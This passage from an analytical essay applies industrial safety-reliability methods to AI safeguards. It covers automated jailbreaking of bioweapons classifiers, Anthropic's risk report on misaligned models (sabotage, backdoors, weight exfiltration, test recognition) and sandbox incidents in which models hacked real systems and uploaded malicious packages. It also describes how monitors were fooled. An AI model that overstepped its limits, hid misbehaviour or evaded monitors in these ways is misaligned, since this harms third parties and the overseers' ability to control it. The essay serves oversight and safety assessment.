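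The company then compared Anvil with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison covered 24 combinations of eight dangerous questions and three generations of classifiers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that Anvil beat the best human result in 23 combinations and equalled it in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties stayed open for weeks or months. Anthropic considered the goal met on 6 October.

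*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, summarised further details that came out in November. In one bounty, testers worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil's universal jailbreaks were also more harmful than the two best from the latest bounty.

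This result is good for Anvil but discouraging for the classifiers, which Anthropic was using in its products. An outsider could not easily repeat it, because Anvil has access to the classifiers' scores and attacks with a model that has no safeguards. When the researchers switched that model's safeguards on, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of the sessions, most of them at the first request. An outsider would need another capable model with weaker safeguards.

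The goal was also for Anvil to outperform bounty participants, not to show that the classifiers fail less often than some limit. Anvil could meet that goal and still miss a weakness that a state would find. All 24 comparisons used the same eight questions.

### What a clean result means

A proof test checks whether a device such as a valve has randomly developed a hidden fault since the last test, and any competent technician who runs it will get the same result. A classifier's weaknesses, like software faults, are present from the day it goes into service. Repeating the same attacks on an unchanged classifier therefore reveals almost nothing new, and whether a test finds a weakness depends on the tester's skill.

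In Anthropic's tests of its safeguards against hacking, the results depended heavily on which automated system searched for ways around them. With similar budgets, its previous system got a guarded model to complete 75 of 124 hacking tasks, and its newer system, Anvil, got it to complete 118. A company with only the older system would have wrongly considered at least 43 tasks blocked. Anvil also generally succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, so even if Anvil finds no way past the safeguards, that result should count for less once a stronger attacking model exists.

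Anthropic gave American and British government testers direct access to classifier scores. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that this sped up the testers' search for weaknesses, and that sustained work uncovers more complex ones than a single evaluation.

The definition of success can also change the result. In another hacking test, outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic rejected nine of the 11 because the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the code. That is reasonable for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could also use both models. If the hazardous event is a successful attack, the nine cases should count unless the less protected model could have done the whole job alone.

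A retest after a repair needs particular care, because a developer can train a classifier to stop the known attacks without making it much better against new ones. Anthropic has figures for this from a different set of classifiers, which keep Claude from revealing its hidden reasoning:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed to succeed in half its sessions, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
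| Requests Anvil needed to succeed in half its sessions, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |

The classifiers improved by a factor of almost 80 against recorded attacks, but when Anvil could adapt, it needed only three to three and a half times as many requests. The recorded attacks would have been a fair guide to how Fable 5.1 performed in real traffic, but a poor guide for Opus 5. Anthropic also made other improvements during the same period.

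One precaution is to hold back some test questions. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had an AI agent improve the safety of a small model. The agent could practise on 338 questions, while another 337 stayed in reserve until it had chosen its final version.

### Failure rate, coverage and interval

The quantities in the valve's PFDavg formula have rough counterparts for a classifier:

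| Valve | Classifier | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | How often attackers obtain a new method that works | No rate |
| Test coverage | Share of those methods that the company's own search would find | The overlap between two searches |
| Test interval | Time between searches | No fixed interval |
| Repair time | Time from finding a method to blocking it | An expectation of days to weeks |

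To measure the overlap between Anvil and the bounties, researchers sampled the records of both searches, and Claude sorted the attacks into 54 strategies. People and Anvil both found 30 of them, people alone found 18, and Anvil alone found six, so Anvil found 63% of the 48 strategies people found. Those it missed were mostly less effective, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for the strategies only Anvil found.

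Ecologists use such an overlap to estimate how many animals two surveys have both missed. Here the method gives a total of 48 × 36 / 30, or about 58 strategies, so both searches would have missed only about four. But it assumes the searches were independent. Some strategies are probably easier for everyone to find, just as some inputs were harder for all of Knight and Leveson's programmers, and researchers can also give Anvil some strategies to start from. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

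The share of jailbreaks that Anthropic's searches find could matter more than how often it searches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers obtain a new universal jailbreak once every two years, Anthropic searches every three months, and a repair takes two weeks. If the searches find every jailbreak, each one stays usable for two months on average, and the classifiers are open to attack 8% of the time. If the searches find only 63% of jailbreaks, and the others stay usable for six months on average until a new classifier happens to block them, the classifiers are open to attack 15% of the time. Searching every month would reduce this only to 12%.

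Unlike a proof test, which can find a fault only after it has occurred, a red team can find a weakness before any attacker does. Removing each weakness in time lowers the failure rate itself.

### Losing effect without wearing out

A classifier can become less effective even if its code and weights stay the same. When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, it acknowledged that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically".

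Attackers learn which methods work and share them. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described relay networks that had let users get around its regional blocks. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks and shared its findings with other AI developers. Sharing findings is useful because a method that gets past one company's safeguards may also get past another's.

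The model that the classifier guards also changes. The probe in Anthropic's newer system reads that model's internal activity, so a new model probably requires a new probe and a new test. Even a classifier that reads only text will receive different answers from a different model.

Traffic can shift towards uses that the tests did not cover. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after it responds. Since June 2026, this method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. On the model Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages do not count misuse that both methods miss. Because the model judges its own conversation,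 an argument that persuaded it to help might also persuade it that the request was harmless.

Finally, a missed attack can do more harm as models improve. Anthropic said in September that lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story published by WDBO. If a successful attack becomes ten times as harmful, a classifier has to miss a tenth as many to keep the expected harm the same. A valve moved to a plant with a more dangerous fluid would also have to fail less often, but a plant rarely changes that much every few months.

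### How long the safeguards held

The dated evidence mainly shows how long safeguards took to break in tests, rather than how long they held in service. The first row below comes from HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, and the others come from 智东西.

| Reported for | Safeguard | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Demonstration of early classifiers | 339 people, eight days, over 300,000 chats | Four teams earned $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks |
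| 2026 | Biological weapons classifiers | One bounty, over seven weeks | Severe jailbreak for one question in eight |
| 2026 | Three generations of these classifiers | Anvil, 24 to 48 hours | At least as severe as the best human result in all 24 combinations |
| 2026 | Hacking safeguards of two models | Two expert teams, over 225 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| 2026 | Hacking safeguards, 24 combinations of task and model | Anvil, 0.5 to 3.5 hours to the first success | Success in all 24 |

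The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but people seem to have found the classifiers considerably harder to break in 2026 than in early 2025. Automation then cut the time needed to break them from weeks to days. An attacker can keep searching for months after a release, while the developer may have only hours or days to test beforehand, so the developer can probably keep up only with a fast automated search.

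There is less evidence on repairs, which are generally expected to take days to weeks. In 2024, Anthropic planned to retrain classifiers rapidly when it found a new jailbreak and, if it could not fix the problem immediately, to adjust the model's instructions in the meantime. Plant staff take similar precautions while a safety function is bypassed.

The longest known gap, which did not involve a jailbreak, lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the biological weapons classifiers did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report on 14 August 2026. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to attempt an attack, but with the invented numbers from the trial allocation, an outage this long would use up the whole yearly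 allowance if contractors made just 2% of the serious attempts.

Neither Anvil nor a bounty would normally find this kind of fault, because the testers attack a classifier that is running. The tests of Buncefield's high-level switch had the same limitation. A much simpler test would help. The company could regularly try every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors, with a request that the classifier must block, and raise an alarm if the model answers. This is the closest counterpart to a valve's proof test, because it checks for a fault that may have appeared since the last test. It needs no skilled attacker, and a computer could run it every hour.

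### What triggers a new assessment

Process companies reassess a safeguard when a set time has passed, when something changes, or when failures exceed expectations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has equivalents for the first two:

| Trigger | Process plant under IEC 61511 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Proof tests at a calculated interval, and an independent assessment, for example every five years | A risk report every three to six months |
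| Change | Review before the change | Published analysis when a significantly more capable model goes on public release, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
| Failure data | New failure rate and, if necessary, a shorter test interval | Continual red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence, with no stated number of failures that forces a reassessment |

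Anthropic's schedule is faster than that of most plants, which suits a technology that changes so quickly, but the policy does not require a new attack on the classifiers for each risk report. The triggers for a separate analysis concern the model, so a new classifier would not by itself require one. Anthropic does promise to keep its safeguards in line with what a report describes or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report.

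Anthropic has changed a test interval before, though for tests of model capabilities rather than safeguards. In 2024 it completed these tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Better tests can justify a longer interval, but SINTEF's guideline requires strong evidence from failure records before a plant doubles one. Anthropic's reason was unrelated to how quickly the risk was changing.

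Anthropic can still act before a release, as it did with the pause in November 2026. That is closer to a plant's management-of-change procedure.

Anthropic's policy contains no retest interval derived from a reliability target. Other developers would also struggle to calculate one, since none of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored had clearly defined its risk tolerance. The closest proposal is in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical safety case, which sets a one-month limit for correcting a failed safeguard.

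Frequent testing is becoming more practical. Anthropic assembled 79 test sessions for the classifiers that protect Claude's hidden reasoning, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. These sessions cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still rank the classifier versions in the same order. A developer could run a similar set after every update and reserve the full search for new models and stronger attackers.

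## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: layered arguments about a misaligned model

The trial allocation for biological weapons left out harm that a model might initiate on its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, has a chapter on this danger. A model is *misaligned* if it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The chapter's hazardous event occurs when a misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely.

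Anthropic describes eight pathways to this event. A model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, or actively sabotage it. It could hide backdoors in code or poison training data to help a future misaligned model. It could copy its own weights to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic. It could also undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

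The chapter covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly stronger overall. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 outside the company.

### An allocation in words

Anthropic separates misalignment that it has already observed from misalignment that it might have missed. Unknown misalignment could be *pervasive*, affecting a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is a product:

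risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause unchecked × probability that the safeguards fail

This has the same form as a row in a LOPA table, and Anthropic adds the rows as a LOPA team would. The entries are mostly words:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm if unchecked | Will safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
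| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate estimate | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Included in the next column | Low | Likely |

To cover what the table leaves out, Anthropic also argues that its eight pathways are sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

The evidence for the first row is that the misalignment seen so far looked like excessive effort to complete a task, without signs of concealment. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic combines four arguments:

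| Evidence | Conclusion about severe pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic found none in earlier models with similar training | Unlikely |
| When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were easy to notice | Somewhat unlikely |
| Problems from the actual training process would probably have appeared during training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits, found none | Unlikely |

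Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, because tests may never produce those situations. Anthropic relies on weaker versions of the same arguments and adds that current models are not capable enough to get every step of a catastrophic plan right.

The safeguards include monitors that examine records of the models' work afterwards, protection of the model weights, reviews of code changes, classifiers that block actions, and *sandboxes*, which isolate a model from outside systems. For harm that staff could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of these would probably happen where monitors operate, that the monitors would probably detect at least one, and that staff would then probably prevent the catastrophe.

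### Putting numbers on the words

An argument can be unlikely to hold even when each of its steps is likely. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. Each step would need a chance of about 95% for the combined chance to reach 80%. The 80% chance for each step is invented, as are all the probabilities in the next table. The table treats "low expected harm" as a small chance of a catastrophic attempt and assumes that pervasive misalignment would always lead to such an attempt.

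| Kind of misalignment | Chance of a catastrophic attempt | Chance that safeguards fail | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.001 to 0.03 |
| Pervasive | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.003 to 0.025 |
| Context-dependent | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.001 to 0.03 |
| Total | | | 0.005 to 0.085 |

The total ranges from one in 200 to one in 12, a wider range than a single SIL covers. If by "low" Anthropic means a chance of an attempt 100 times smaller than assumed here, the total would still be between 0.003 and 0.026, because the pervasive row would then provide nearly all of it. Anthropic's claim about safeguards is weakest in that row, so the result depends on how confidently Anthropic can say that pervasive misalignment does not exist.

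The four arguments for that claim are separate pieces of evidence about one question, so their "unlikely" verdicts cannot simply be multiplied and do not make the answer four times as certain. Each argument should count only for what it adds to the others.

### One ability that weakens several claims

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally without being noticed. This supports most of the other claims, because Anthropic would probably have seen any misbehaviour that a model could not hide. Finding none is therefore good evidence, though it would mean little if a model could hide its misbehaviour.

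Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experience with earlier models puts the chance of pervasive misalignment at 10%. A well-behaved model always passes the alignment assessment, and a misaligned one passes one time in five. The chance that a model is misaligned after passing is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

If the safeguards then fail 40% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.9%. But if a misaligned model can recognise tests and always pass them, the assessment provides no evidence, and the chance of misalignment stays at 10%. If the same ability lets the model get past the safeguards 90% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 9%, ten times as high. Even 9% is too low, because the 10% came from earlier models that might also have recognised their tests.

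Anthropic's list of limitations includes this problem. Anthropic warns that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that they may be aware of being tested more often, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A model that recognises tests would make at least three of these uncertainties worse, so the four are not independent, although listing them separately could suggest that they are.

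There is evidence that models recognise tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. Researchers found this by examining the model's internal activity. The finding shows that the model's written reasoning was incomplete, but not that it behaved worse when it suspected nothing. The later Mythos 5.1 is one of the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its visible reasoning contains and at completing covert side tasks, although Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term deception or evasion of oversight.

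Anthropic had made a similar argument about Mythos Preview in April, concluding that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in a post that such assessments were not yet critical because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This means that some of the risk reduction credited to testing comes from the models' limited capability, and the next model may be more capable.

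### A hazard that can influence its safeguards

Unlike high pressure in a separator, which cannot affect whether a technician tests the valve, a model may help to build, operate and evaluate the safeguards against it. Four of the eight pathways in Anthropic's risk report would weaken protection against later models, through bad safety research, backdoors or poisoned data. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which could catch real mistakes but should not count as an independent check on whether Claude is misaligned.

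Training also links two factors that a LOPA team would treat separately, because it determines both how often a model attempts something harmful (the demand rate) and how the model responds to monitoring. For example, if developers penalise a model whenever its visible reasoning mentions breaking a rule, the model may stop breaking rules or may only stop mentioning them.

For example, suppose a model makes ten harmful attempts and a monitor catches nine. After more training, the model makes five attempts but hides them better, and the monitor catches three. Detected attempts have fallen by two thirds, so the training appears to have worked, but undetected attempts have doubled from one to two.

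*Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's whole report, lists several relevant problems that Anthropic disclosed, including training that exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Grading the reasoning could weaken every monitor that reads it.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Sandboxing during tests is one of the blocking measures in the risk report. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic disclosed that this safeguard had failed. In cybersecurity tests by its partner Irregular, models had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve secret information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

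In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents involving seven test runs:

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository; 15 systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs |
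| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. But the misconfiguration that removed this barrier also made the instructions false, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A single mistake therefore weakened both the sandbox and the training that should have stopped a model from attacking third parties. The classifiers that normally block hacking were off, as is standard in such tests. Irregular had built all the test environments involved, much as one contractor looked after both overfill devices at Buncefield.

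In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were also misaligned. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

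Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the incidents, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task, which is consistent with the report's claim that covert, pervasive misalignment is unlikely. However, it acknowledged that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known problems could be. This weakens the report's claim that known misalignment has low expected harm. The pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, partly because they had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

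### How long the fault stayed hidden

In proof-testing terms, the open connection was a dangerous undetected failure. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have found the incidents. Anthropic later discovered the Opus 4.6 incident, which had gone undetected from January until August.

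The first search missed that incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts involving internet access. A broader search covered about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found the four known incidents but no others of similar or greater severity. The coverage is much better, but finding four incidents that staff already knew about does not show how many unknown ones the search would miss.

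The raw counts could also mislead an engineer looking for a failure rate, because a run doesn't test the model's restraint if the model never reaches the internet or can solve its exercise without it. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which would be in the SIL 4 range if every run counted as a demand.

A separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute suggests a much higher rate under more demanding conditions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people or organisations. That is about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500, although the tests differed and the actions varied. The institute had deliberately provided internet access, so this was not another failure of isolation. Anthropic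 had not yet reviewed these transcripts when it published the risk report.

### Monitors of internal agents

After the incidents, Anthropic checked whether its monitoring and blocking systems would have stopped the three cases it had studied in depth:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that can block actions immediately | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Hacking classifiers used with the model Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
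| Classifiers for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 |

Mythos 5's reasoning led the last kind of monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. So the flawed reasoning that allowed the attack would also have defeated a safeguard against it.

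The same problem limits how much the developer benefits from repeated attempts. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of detecting each attempt, it has a 99% chance of detecting at least one of 20. But if there is a 30% chance that all the attempts involve an argument the monitor never flags, the chance of detection cannot exceed 70%, however many attempts the model makes.

A reviewer may judge better when it sees less context. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw only individual outputs from the incident were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Even a monitor based on the same model can therefore add some protection if it does not see the suspect model's argument.

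In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the notes and brainstorming behind the attack, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

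That conclusion depends on models having to plan in writing. In October 2026 METR also reported several ways for an agent to avoid the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes more thorough monitoring, better isolation and new requirements for outside testers. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A company that relied on training alone would still face a high demand rate in such situations.

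### What outside reviewers could check

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their relatively lightweight review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review. Reviewers who rely only on a report can check whether its claims follow from the evidence presented but not whether a sandbox is isolated, just as HSE's reviewers could not have found a missing padlock by reading a LOPA study.

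METR reviewed a different chapter using extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But it thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and so disputed a judgement that determines what the company should do next.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sent it a revised version within weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the 2026 incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees, which should let METR check the safeguards more directly.

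### Likelihoods that nobody can check

There is a good case for expressing these probabilities in words rather than numbers. Nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind, and estimating the probability of an unknown flaw depends partly on judging what researchers have failed to imagine. A figure such as 0.001 could make that judgement look like a measurement. By distinguishing "likely" from "somewhat likely", Anthropic at least shows where it is less confident, and because it states its claims separately, critics can challenge the weak ones.

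But a rating of "low" cannot be compared with a numerical limit. With the invented ranges above, a company that tolerated a one-in-100 chance of catastrophe could not tell whether it had met its target. The risk could also triple between two reports and still count as "low". Ziosi and colleagues note that emerging safety practices in frontier AI can depart from established risk management.

Anthropic could describe the deepest uncertainties in words and still give numbers where it has records. It could publish how many planted attempts each monitor misses, how many of those the next monitor also misses, and how often sandboxes turn out to be open. "Likely to be mitigated" is compatible with almost any number of incidents short of a catastrophe, but four incidents in one year would have contradicted an assumed rate of one escape from a test environment every ten years.
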